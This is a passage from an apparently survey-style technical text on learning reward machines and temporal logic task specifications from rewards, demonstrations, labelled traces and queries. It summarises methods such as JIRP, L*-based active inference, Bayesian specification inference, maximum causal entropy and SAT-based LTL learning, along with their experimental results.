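| Car | 100 | 100,000 steps | near zero reward after up to 2 million steps |
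| Office, 9 × 12 cells, four tasks | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft, 21 × 21 cells, four tasks | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward after 600,000 steps |

The heuristic has no guarantee, but this caused no visible problems. In one typical run with the car, JIRP ended with a machine that looked different from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of propositions that could occur on that map. The learner cannot distinguish two such machines and does not need to.

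The comparison favours JIRP partly because the first baseline has a limited memory. One office task is to visit the office, get coffee, return to the office and then go to the mail. The baseline records that the robot has been to the office but not how many times, so its memory is the same before and after the second visit. The experiment shows that a learner can discover a useful memory from rewards, but it gives less evidence about how JIRP would compare with other methods that also learn what to remember.

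### Asking questions instead of waiting for mistakes

JIRP revises its hypothesis only when it stumbles on a contradiction. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, have the learner look for the missing information. (A finite reward automaton is a reward machine with a finite set of possible rewards.)

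Xu and colleagues adapt L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular sequence belongs to the language the automaton should accept. An equivalence query checks whether the current hypothesis is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a beginning, each column is a continuation, and each entry shows whether the two together make an acceptable sequence. If two beginnings have identical rows, L* treats them as leading to the same state. Gaps and inconsistencies in the table determine which membership queries to ask next.

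A robot in an office has no teacher, so it has to answer the questions by acting. For the flask robot, a membership query might be whether the sequence *kitchen*, corridor, *office* earns the rewards 0, 0, 1. To carry out this sequence, the robot builds a small temporary reward machine that gives it a point for each correct step, and it learns to collect these points using a separate table of values. If the environment's rewards contradict the query, the robot answers no. It also answers no if it has not completed the sequence after 500 episodes, but it corrects this answer if the sequence turns up later.

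To answer an equivalence query, the robot pursues the environment's rewards under the current hypothesis until an episode contradicts that hypothesis. This part is close to JIRP, and Xu and colleagues prove convergence under the same condition on episode length.

They also prove that a finite reward automaton can encode any history-dependent reward with finitely many values, as long as episodes have a maximum length. If a bounded reward has infinitely many values, an automaton can approximate it to any desired accuracy. But the proof in effect stores each history separately, which is the approach that makes learning intractable, so it doesn't show that a small automaton exists.

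The tests again used an office and a Minecraft grid, with longer tasks. The letters stand for places in the office that the robot had to visit in the given order.

| Task | Training limit (steps) | Active version | JIRP with the SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1 million | 0.2 million | not reached |
| Office: b, c, a, b, c, a | 2 million | 1.8 million | not reached |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
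| Minecraft: make a hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
| Minecraft: make a spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

Two other baselines did not reach an optimal policy on any of these tasks. One was PPO, a widely used neural-network method, which took a history of states as input. The other followed *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), where the learner looks for a new machine when it encounters propositions that the current machine did not predict, regardless of the reward.

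The active version came first every time, but its lead is hard to measure because "not reached" may only mean that JIRP hit the training limit. JIRP did solve the third office task, which has at least as many stages as any other and had the largest training limit. The paper describes the smallest lead as "88.8% faster", but 4.0 million is 88.9 per cent of 4.5 million, so the saving was about 11 per cent.

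### Reusing a formula in another task

In *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Topcu (2019) also use inferred properties to transfer knowledge from a source task to a target task. They infer formulas with explicit time limits from a learner's early attempts, then base the transfer on what the formulas have in common.

In their first test, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid must reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. It doesn't know where the regions are. It gets a reward of 100 at the end if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. In the target task, the regions are elsewhere and the robot must stay for 5 time units.

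Each robot first ran 10,000 episodes of ordinary q-learning. Only 46 succeeded in the source task and 19 in the target task. Xu and Topcu labelled these as good, added 200 random failures for each task, and searched for a formula that separates the two groups. To the share of trajectories that a formula φ classifies correctly, they add a small bonus for its information gain:

$$-\frac{\log P(\phi)}{L}$$

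Here $P(\phi)$ is the probability that a trajectory picked at random satisfies φ, and $L$ is the trajectory's length. The formula "true" gets no bonus, because every trajectory satisfies it. The bonus does a similar job to Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with a random agent. For the two tasks, the search returned

$$\mathsf{F}_{[1,15]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,4]}\,green\;\wedge\;\mathsf{F}_{[21,39]}\,yellow$$
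$$\mathsf{F}_{[5,18]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,5]}\,green\;\wedge\;\mathsf{F}_{[24,39]}\,yellow$$

The first one means that the robot enters the green region between times 1 and 15, stays for 4 time units, and is in the yellow region at some point between times 21 and 39. The search also had to find the regions, and it found three of the four exactly.

The two formulas have the same operators in the same order, so they pass Xu and Topcu's test for whether knowledge can carry over. Xu and Topcu translate each formula into an automaton with clocks and add its state and clock readings to the robot's state. They then match the two automata part by part. For instance, a cell two steps left of the green region in the target task starts with the values learned two steps left of the green region in the source task.

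| Method in the target task | Average episodes to reach an optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with a memory of the last five states | 834,590 |
| Q-learning with a formula inferred without the information bonus | not reached in 2 million |
| Q-learning with the inferred formula | 13,850 |
| The same, starting from the source task's values | 2,220 |

The second row is the most useful evidence here about inferring properties. Without the bonus, the search stretched the yellow region across most of the width of the grid. The resulting formula still met the required 95 per cent accuracy on the labelled trajectories but was too vague for the robot to learn the task from it.

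The last row understates the training that transfer requires, because it leaves out the 10,000 episodes that produced the formula and all the training on the source task. In a second test, where the robot had to keep returning to a blue region, transfer sped up only early learning. The robot first passed a total reward of 1,000 after 610 episodes with transfer, instead of 1,540 without it, but it needed about 6,000 episodes to reach an optimal policy in both cases.

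Xu and Topcu acknowledge that early episodes may not reveal the whole task, so the formula can be incomplete or biased. One of their suggestions is to alternate between inference and learning, as JIRP does.

### Inferring the machine without seeing rewards

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, again consider an observer who watches another agent but sees no rewards. The observer knows the MDP, its propositions and an upper limit $u_{\max}$ on the number of states in the agent's reward machine. It also knows the agent's prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state after each history of propositions up to some length.

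The inference relies on the fact that if the agent behaves differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different states of its reward machine. For example, in the corridor, the flask robot tends to head for the office if it has been to the kitchen and for the kitchen if it has not. The histories "*kitchen*, corridor" and "*office*, corridor" must therefore lead to different machine states.

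Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a SAT solver. The solver's variables encode, for every proposition and every two machine states, whether reading that proposition takes the machine from the first state to the second. As in JIRP, the search starts with one state and adds more until a solution exists. One pair of histories after which the agent behaves differently rules out the one-state machine. Ordinary IRL on the product of the MDP and the machine then gives the rewards.

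However, an agent can behave identically in two different machine states, so the observer can recover the machine only up to what Shehab and colleagues call policy equivalence. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given MDP if their optimal policies lead to the same behaviour after every possible history. Machines that always output the same rewards are policy-equivalent, and so are many machines whose rewards differ.

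They prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the MDP. When a history is run through the true machine and a candidate together, there are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of an MDP state and two machine states, so a longer history must repeat one. Removing the steps between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination.

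The same argument greatly reduces the episode length JIRP needs to expose a wrong hypothesis. For a three-state machine in an office with 108 cells, that length is 108 × 9 = 972 steps, within the 1,000 that Xu and colleagues used.

In practice, much shorter histories were enough. In one example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 × 4 grid. The bound for a four-state machine is 256, but histories of length 6 left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its three non-start states named in different orders. The solver took under a second once Shehab and colleagues specified that staying longer in a room makes no difference, which cut the constraints from 168,341 to 7,264.

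Another example shows that policy equivalence can hide the difference between success and failure. A robot stacks three blocks and should reach arrangement *a* and then *b* without passing through a forbidden arrangement *d*. It gets a reward of 1 at every step forever if it succeeds, but 0.2 once and nothing afterwards if it passes through *d*. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four machine states, the true number, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. The smallest machine that fitted had three states, because it merged permanent success and permanent failure into one.

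The method also requires exact action probabilities after every history, which a finite set of demonstrations can only approximate. Shehab and colleagues leave open how many demonstrations would be enough. They assume that the agent is optimal for a mixture of reward and randomness, so that every possible action has some probability and every history eventually occurs.

In their next paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) do without the list of propositions as well as the rewards, so the observer has to work out which features of a state matter to the task. They show what trajectory data is sufficient for this. In an active version, the observer needs less data because it can ask to see particular trajectories continued. So far they have demonstrated the method on grid worlds.

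## How can candidate formulas be given probabilities?

When several machines fit the same behaviour, a SAT solver provides no basis for choosing between them. Kasenberg and Scheutz's scores rank formulas, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) object in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that such scores are not likelihoods, so an observer cannot use them to calculate how probable each formula is.

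An observer needs probabilities when it has to act before it is certain. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to set a dinner table from a teacher who always puts down the dishes before the cutlery. The order could be a social convention or a coincidence, and the robot should account for both possibilities while it works.

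Bayes' theorem combines two numbers for each formula φ. The prior $P(\varphi)$ is its probability before the observer has seen any behaviour. The likelihood $P(D\mid\varphi)$ is the probability that a demonstrator with that goal would produce the demonstrations $D$. The posterior, which is the formula's probability given the demonstrations, is proportional to their product:

$$P(\varphi\mid D)=\frac{P(\varphi)\,P(D\mid\varphi)}{\sum_{\varphi'}P(\varphi')\,P(D\mid\varphi')}$$

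Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that "dishes first" is a rule, and a teacher without the rule would put the dishes first half the time. After five demonstrations with the dishes first, the likelihood is 1 with the rule and 1/32 without it, so the probability of the rule rises to 0.78.

The likelihood is the difficult part, because it requires a model of what someone with a given goal would do and how often they would fail.

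### A template and a prior

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoid modelling the demonstrator in detail. They consider only formulas that join three types of clause with ∧:

- G *τ*, for a condition that must always hold, such as keeping clear of an obstacle.
- F *ω*, for a subtask that the agent must complete at some point.
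- (¬*ω*₂) U *ω*₁, which means that subtask 2 must not be complete until subtask 1 is.

Clauses about subtasks can also be conditional, so that a piece of cutlery only has to be on the table if the meal requires it. The observer knows the propositions and the possible subtasks, and has to infer which clauses belong in the formula.

The prior is a procedure for drawing formulas at random. It includes each possible G clause and each possible F clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three procedures for ordering the subtasks. The simplest puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. Another divides them into several sequences with no constraints between them, and the third arranges them in trees, where each subtask must come before everything on the branches below it. With eight subtasks and one obstacle, the procedure with several sequences allows about 202 million formulas.

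Shah and colleagues avoid scoring every candidate formula by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly from one formula to another so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. They drew 10,000 samples.

### A likelihood that favours demanding formulas

A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the formula true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely without other information, so a demonstration would satisfy the formula by chance with probability $1/2^N$. They give the formula a likelihood proportional to $2^N$ for each demonstration that satisfies it. An extra clause that holds in ten demonstrations therefore multiplies the likelihood by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

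This follows the "size principle" from research on how people learn concepts. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a later paper from the same group, explains that if the data fit both a restrictive hypothesis and a looser one, the restrictive one has the greater likelihood. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses, but it favoured simple formulas that all the demonstrations satisfied and that gave little information about the task.

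The likelihood uses no information about the world, so the same program works for any task. But it also gives every clause equal credit, however easy the clause is to satisfy. If an office building has a basement with no door, G ¬*basement* gets the same factor of 1,024 after ten demonstrations as a rule that takes effort to follow.

Shah and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations are acceptable but allow for an occasional failure. They set the penalty so that one demonstration that violates a formula cancels four that satisfy it. The penalty is stricter than this ratio suggests when a clause is added to a long formula. Suppose the observer has 12 correct clauses and is considering a thirteenth. Each demonstration that satisfies the new clause doubles the likelihood. Each one that breaks it halves the likelihood 64 times, 12 for the lost credit that the shorter formula would have earned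 and 4 × 13 = 52 for the penalty. With enough data, the inferred formula would omit a genuine rule that the demonstrator accidentally breaks in 2 per cent of demonstrations.

### Threats, waypoints and dinner plates

In the first test, a simulated agent moved around a plane, visiting points of interest and avoiding threats. When three of the five points had to be visited in a fixed order and the other two could be visited at any time, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. Inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. A method by Kong, Jones and Belta, which tries all shorter formulas before longer ones, finished in 33 minutes when limited to three clauses, but its formulas contained none of the relevant rules. When the limit was five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

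The second test used 71 demonstrations by people setting a real table. They had to place eight pieces, three of them in a stack, without letting their wrists get too close to a centrepiece. Shah and colleagues measured the similarity between the true and inferred formulas as the number of clauses in both divided by the number in either. Similarity exceeded 90 per cent in both domains. With the prior that allows several sequences, the model identified the true formula in every case.

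With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had an extra clause putting the fork before the spoon. Sixty-seven demonstrations satisfied it and four did not, so this order was probably a habit. It's odd that the clause survived. By the calculation above, it should have gained 67 doublings and lost 4 × 64 = 256, since the true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of the stack). Either the sampling missed a better formula, or the program's penalty was milder than the one described.

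These tests favour the method because each true formula fits the template. The method could not infer a task such as "help the patient if and only if the latest signal was consent" from any amount of data, because that task doesn't fit the template.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that also learns from demonstrations labelled as unacceptable. In air-combat exercises with friendly and hostile aircraft, its outputs agreed well with the judgements of an expert acting as mission commander.

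### Acting on a belief

A trace either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but there are several ways to satisfy a belief spread over many formulas. Shah and colleagues consider four criteria for a planner:

- Most likely: satisfy the most probable formula and ignore the rest.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: maximise the total probability of the satisfied formulas.
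- Chance constrained: keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk, and apply minimum regret to those.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.7 to "go to the office" and 0.3 to "get coffee, then go to the office". For minimum regret, a satisfied formula adds its probability to the reward and a violated one subtracts it. Going straight to the office earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while getting coffee first satisfies both formulas and earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The robot should therefore get coffee first, even though it probably doesn't have to.

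If the formulas conflict, the criteria can lead to opposite actions. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the agent to visit a certain place, and a third with probability 0.8 requires the visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because there are more of them, while minimum regret satisfies the third. But minimum regret doesn't account for how serious a violation would be. It would satisfy a formula with probability 0.8 about where to put the forks over a conflicting formula with probability 0.05 that forbids injuring anyone.

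Shah and colleagues prove that any such problem is equivalent to an MDP. They run the automata for all the formulas side by side and give a reward when every automaton has reached a final state. The combined automaton is therefore a reward machine, so the robot can use the same shortcut as in JIRP and update the values for every machine state after each move.

They tested this with a belief inferred from 30 of the dinner-table demonstrations. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. In simulation, each attempt to place a piece succeeded with probability 0.8. The table shows 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion:

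| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs that broke a true constraint | Different placement orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Using only the most probable formula led to failure in about half of the runs, and in 8 of 20 runs on a real robot arm, where the other criteria produced no failures. With δ = 0.3 the robot did well even though it had discarded the true formula, presumably because the three formulas it kept together included all the necessary constraints. Caution reduced the variety of the robot's behavior. The robot that considered all 25 formulas used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders for placing the pieces.

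### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a model of the world in their likelihood. They define a specification as a set of fixed-length traces. They then compare $p$, the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the specification, with $r$, the probability that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random satisfies it.

To turn these into a likelihood, they adapt maximum entropy IRL, the method they had run on the lava grid. Here the only thing known about the demonstrator is $p$. The resulting distribution therefore changes how often traces satisfy φ, but otherwise leaves their relative probabilities as they would be for the random agent:

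$$\Pr(\xi\mid\varphi)=\Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{rand}}(\xi)\times\begin{cases}p/r & \text{if the trace } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\[2pt](1-p)/(1-r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In practice, the observer estimates $p$ as the share of the $n$ demonstrations that satisfy φ. Multiplying the likelihoods and taking the logarithm gives the formula's support relative to random behaviour:

$$n\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\,\right]$$

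The unit is the nat, and each additional nat makes the demonstrations about 2.7 times as probable under the formula as under random behaviour. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations satisfy formula A, which a random agent satisfies with probability 0.2. All ten satisfy formula B, but a random agent would do so with probability 0.8:

$$A:\quad 10\left[0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right]=13.54-2.08\approx 11.5$$
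$$B:\quad 10\,\ln\frac{1}{0.8}\approx 2.2$$

The demonstrations are about 95,000 times as probable under A as under random behaviour, but only about nine times as probable under B. A has far more support despite the failure, because random behaviour would be very unlikely to satisfy it nine times out of ten. "True" has $p = r = 1$, so it gets no support.

The method also works for the coffee robot's simplest goal, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's score could not detect. A random robot gets coffee to the office within three moves with probability 0.045. If eight of ten robots deliver the coffee and two spill it, the evidence for the goal is about 20 nats. But a specification is still either true or false of a trace, so in SlimChance the observed and random rates are both 0 for G *good*, and thirty tries in a row provide no evidence.

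The formula for the support has an unwanted symmetry, because both φ and ¬φ get high support if a demonstrator satisfies φ much less often than chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator is at least as good as random, and they give φ a probability of 0 if the demonstrator satisfies it less often than random actions would. This assumption is weak and lets the method cope with unlabelled failures. But if a beginner is so clumsy that random actions would do better, the observer rules out the true task and may conclude that the beginner is trying to fail.

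Another danger is overfitting. A specification that contains only the ten observed traces might have a one-in-a-million chance of being satisfied at random, which would give it 138 nats. The method therefore relies on a limited list of candidates. In a grid world with water and lava, the robot already had rules to recharge and avoid lava, and the list had 930 candidates for an additional rule. The method found the right one, "do not recharge while wet", from five demonstrations.

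The search took 95 seconds. Calculating $r$ is the slowest step, at 0.4 seconds on average. If one formula implies another, a random agent can't satisfy the first more often than the second. So among formulas that hold for the same demonstrations, the most demanding one always has the most support. The algorithm starts from the most demanding formulas and calculates $r$ only when a weaker formula covers more demonstrations, so it needed 172 calculations instead of 930.

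### Separating choice from luck

The 2018 model changes the probabilities of whole traces, which include the results of chance as well as the agent's actions, so the predicted agent is too optimistic. Suppose a robot has to get into a locked office. It can fetch the key, which always works, or guess the door code, which works one time in ten. A random robot tries each method half the time and gets in with probability 0.55. If the demonstrator always gets in, the model predicts the same mix of traces that successful random robots produce. In that mix, the robot guesses the code in one run out of eleven, and every guess is right.

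Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia correct this with maximum causal entropy, which does not allow an agent's choice to depend on events that have not happened yet. They calculate the agent's policy backwards from the end of the episode. Write $\xi_t$ for the history up to step $t$. At the end, the value $V$ is θ if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. At earlier steps,

$$Q(a,\xi_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(\xi_{t+1})\mid \xi_t,a\big],\qquad V(\xi_t)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(a,\xi_t)},\qquad \pi(a\mid\xi_t)=e^{Q(a,\xi_t)-V(\xi_t)}$$

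The expectation uses the environment's real probabilities, so only the choice of action depends on the goal. The parameter θ, called the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as θ grows it approaches the best policy. θ is chosen so that the policy succeeds as often as the demonstrator. In the locked office example, guessing has a value of 0.1θ and fetching the key a value of θ. With θ = 5, the robot guesses about 1 per cent of the time, and nine out of ten guesses fail.

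This model can also learn from the way a demonstration fails. The 2018 model gives every failed trace the same factor, $(1-p)/(1-r)$, whether the agent was blown off course or wandered aimlessly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia gave both models one failed attempt to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, in a world where the agent sometimes slips. The 2018 model ranked the true task below both of its parts and below random behaviour. The newer model gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood of any of these alternatives. Kasenberg and Scheutz also designed their action-based score to learn from the way demonstrations fail.

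The main experiment used six unlabelled demonstrations of the full task, with water and lava and a limit of ten steps. One failed because the agent kept slipping.

| Candidate task | Log likelihood relative to random behaviour (nats) |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava; do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava; recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge; do not recharge while wet | 15 |
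| All three (the true task) | 27 |

The true task easily ranks first, although two of its three rules look worse than random behaviour on their own. Those two probably do badly alone because an agent that only had to avoid lava would stay well away from it and have no reason to head for a recharging tile. An observer who tested the rules one at a time would have rejected both.

The drawback is the number of histories, which exceeds a billion for ten steps with four actions and two possible results for each action. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a data structure called a binary decision diagram to merge histories once their differences no longer matter to the task. The diagram for the true task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. They prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with episode length.

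The model assumes that the demonstrator knows the true probabilities and usually picks the better action. If a robot wrongly believes that the door code works nine times out of ten, it will keep guessing. The observer will then conclude that the robot is very irrational or doesn't want to get in. Whether behaviour can ever separate goals from mistakes remains open here.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia do not solve how to choose the candidates or how to set their priors. They consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) uses the same kind of policy to measure how surprising the demonstrations would be for a given task, adding up the surprise of each one. One can then search for tasks that make the demonstrations less surprising.

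### What a detour reveals

In the 2018 model, the demonstrator has no reason to be efficient. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies a formula while also keeping some quantity low, such as the length of its path. Every detour is then evidence about the task. If the flask robot goes from the corridor to the kitchen and then to the office, it makes three moves when it could have reached the office in one, so its task must have required the kitchen.

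They assume that the demonstrator's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost, for a known δ. The method then works as follows:

1. Propose a formula that is true of all the demonstrations, starting with the smallest.
2. Search for a trajectory that satisfies this formula and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.
3. If there is one, reject the formula, because a demonstrator with that task would not have paid so much more. Add the cheap trajectory to a list of bad examples, which later formulas must exclude, and return to step 1.
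4. If there isn't one for any demonstration, accept the formula.

The method thus creates its own negative examples, so nobody has to supply them. With δ = 0.5, the flask robot's three moves give a limit of 3/1.5 = 2. Going straight to the office takes one move, which is below the limit, so the observer rejects F *office*. With δ = 2 the limit is 1, and the observer keeps F *office* no matter how often the robot visits the kitchen.

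An observer learns less from a demonstration in which the agent takes no detour. In an example from Chou and colleagues, the agent must visit one region before another. If the shortest path through both regions visits them in that order anyway, the observer can't tell that the order matters. The observer needs a demonstration from a different starting point, where following the order makes the path longer.

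Their method also infers where the regions are, which the other methods in this section take as given. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at any well-behaved local minimum of a cost $c$ under a constraint $g \le 0$:

$$\nabla c+\lambda\nabla g=0,\qquad \lambda g=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The shortest path across an empty floor is a straight line. If a demonstrated path bends, a small change at the bend would shorten it, so $\nabla c$ is not zero. Then $\lambda$ is not zero, and the condition $\lambda g = 0$ implies $g = 0$. The bend must therefore lie on the boundary of a region that the agent had to enter or avoid. The observer still needs to know how many regions there are and what kind of shape they have.

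Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. They tested it in simulation on a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor drone. For systems this complicated, the practical search in step 2 can miss a trajectory that would rule out a wrong formula. The method also doesn't give the formula a probability, so a planner can't weigh it against others as it can with Shah and colleagues' method.

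This approach requires much more of the demonstrator than the maximum-entropy methods do. If the demonstrator is less efficient than δ allows, the best way of doing the true task becomes a counterexample, and the observer rejects the true formula. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations. That would reveal a demonstrator whose costs vary, but if the demonstrator always made the same unnecessary trip to the kitchen, the observer would mistake the trip for part of the task.

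## What can be learned from positive examples, corrupted traces, queries or whole policies?

Chou and colleagues need no bad examples because they assume that the demonstrator takes a near-optimal route. An observer who cannot assume this needs other information to rule out wrong formulas. This may come from labels on the traces, expectations about normal behaviour, a limit on sensor errors, complete models of several policies, or a person who can answer questions.

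### Labelled good and bad traces

With labelled traces, the standard task is to find a smallest formula that separates the good traces from the bad. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) presented what they believe was the first method that does this for all of LTL without a template. Like Xu and colleagues' search for reward machines, their method uses a SAT solver.

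They measure the size of a formula by its number of different subformulas, so a repeated part counts once. For example, (*p* U G *q*) ∨ X G *q* has eight symbols but a size of 6, because G *q* occurs twice. The method tries the sizes $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ in turn until the solver finds a formula that separates the traces. The translation into propositional logic uses three kinds of true-or-false variable:

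- $x_{i,\lambda}$ means that part $i$ of the unknown formula is the symbol λ, which can be a proposition or an operator.
- $l_{i,j}$ and $r_{i,j}$ mean that part $j$ is the left or right argument of part $i$.
- $y_{i,t}$, with a separate copy for each trace, means that the subformula starting at part $i$ holds at step $t$.

Some constraints ensure that the first two kinds of variable describe a proper formula, with one symbol for each part. Others make the $y$ variables follow the meaning of the operators. For instance, if part $i$ is X and its argument is part $j$, then $y_{i,t}$ must equal $y_{j,t+1}$. The last constraints require the whole formula to be true at step 0 of every good trace and false at step 0 of every bad one. When the solver finds values that satisfy the constraints, the $x$, $l$ and $r$ variables give the formula.

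The flask robot shows what the method does with a growing set of examples. The robot should visit the kitchen before the office, and a dash stands for a step in the corridor. Each row adds one trace to those above it:

| Traces | A smallest separating formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Good: –, *kitchen*, –, *office*, – <br> Bad: –, *office*, –, *kitchen*, – | X *kitchen* | 2 |
| Good: –, –, *kitchen*, –, *office*, – | X ¬*office* | 3 |
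| Bad: –, –, *office*, –, *kitchen*, – | (¬*office*) U *kitchen* | 4 |

The first two answers describe only where the robot is at step 1, and ruling out both takes a fourth trace. Neider and Gavran prove that their method always stops and returns a formula of minimal size, provided that no trace is labelled both good and bad. That formula may still not be the intended one. If several smallest formulas fit the traces, the method returns an arbitrary one, although a user can ask for more.

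The search takes a lot of computation because the underlying problem is hard. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that deciding whether a small enough formula exists is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) shows that the task remains NP-complete for many restricted versions of LTL, including one with only "next" and "and", even if the traces contain only two symbols.

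Neider and Gavran therefore offer a faster method that doesn't guarantee the smallest formula. It runs the exact method on small groups of traces and combines the resulting formulas into a decision tree, which classifies a trace by checking one formula after another. They tested both methods on 192 sets of random traces, labelled using common LTL patterns. The exact method often timed out on sets of more than about 200 ten-step traces. With its default settings, the decision-tree method never timed out and took 21 seconds on average. About 70 per cent of its formulas were as small as the exact method's, but a few were four times as large.

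Later methods trade off speed and guarantees differently. In their survey, Neider and Roy sort them into three groups. Some use constraint solvers, as Neider and Gavran do, and most of these also guarantee a smallest formula. Others enumerate formulas directly, in one case on graphics processors, and some of these guarantee only that the formula they return fits the data. The third group trains neural networks to suggest formulas and offers no guarantee.

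### Only good traces

Without bad traces, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which is why Roy and colleagues look for a most demanding formula within a size limit. Their method for automata applies this idea most directly:

1. Start with the one-state automaton that accepts every trace.
2. Ask a SAT solver for an automaton within the size limit that accepts all the examples and rejects everything the current automaton rejects, plus at least one trace more.
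3. If there is one, make it the current automaton and return to step 2. If not, return the current automaton.

To compare two automata, the solver runs them side by side. Whenever the current automaton ends in a rejecting state, the new one must also end in one. The solver has only finitely many pairs of states to check, so it does not have to list the traces.

Checking whether one LTL formula implies another is harder, so for formulas Roy and colleagues combine the solver with artificial bad examples generated as the method runs. This was about three times as fast, on average, as using the artificial examples alone. For automata, the method above needed about a tenth as many rounds as an earlier method based on artificial bad examples, but took a similar amount of time.

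The size limit strongly affects the answer. Suppose an observer has only the two good traces from the table. With a limit of 2, four formulas qualify apart from "true": F *kitchen*, F *office*, ¬*kitchen* and ¬*office*. None implies another, so the method can return any of them. The last two only mean that the robot doesn't start in the named room. With a limit of 4, F *kitchen* no longer qualifies because (¬*office*) U *kitchen* also fits and implies it.

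The method doesn't need an MDP because whether one formula is stricter than another depends only on the formulas. For the same reason, it can return facts about the building instead of rules the robot follows.

### Comparing behaviour with expectations

An observer who knows what normal behaviour looks like can prefer formulas that are surprising given that knowledge. *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which recent weather records fit both "whenever it is rainy, the next day will be sunny" and "whenever it is sunny, the next day will be rainy". Only the second rule differs much from what people remember about the region.

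Suppose, with made-up numbers, that sun used to follow a rainy day 80 per cent of the time and rain used to follow a sunny day 10 per cent of the time. At those rates, the probability that five rainy days would all be followed by sun is 0.33, while the probability that five sunny days would all be followed by rain is 0.00001. The reader therefore learns more about how the weather has changed from the rule that rain follows a sunny day.

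Xu and colleagues measure this by information gain. Apart from a factor for the amount of data, the gain is the same as the support that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues calculate for a specification, except that prior expectations replace the random agent. When every trajectory satisfies the formula, the gain reduces to the bonus that Xu and Topcu later used to transfer formulas between tasks. The method searches for the formula with the highest gain among those that are short enough and true of a large enough share of the data.

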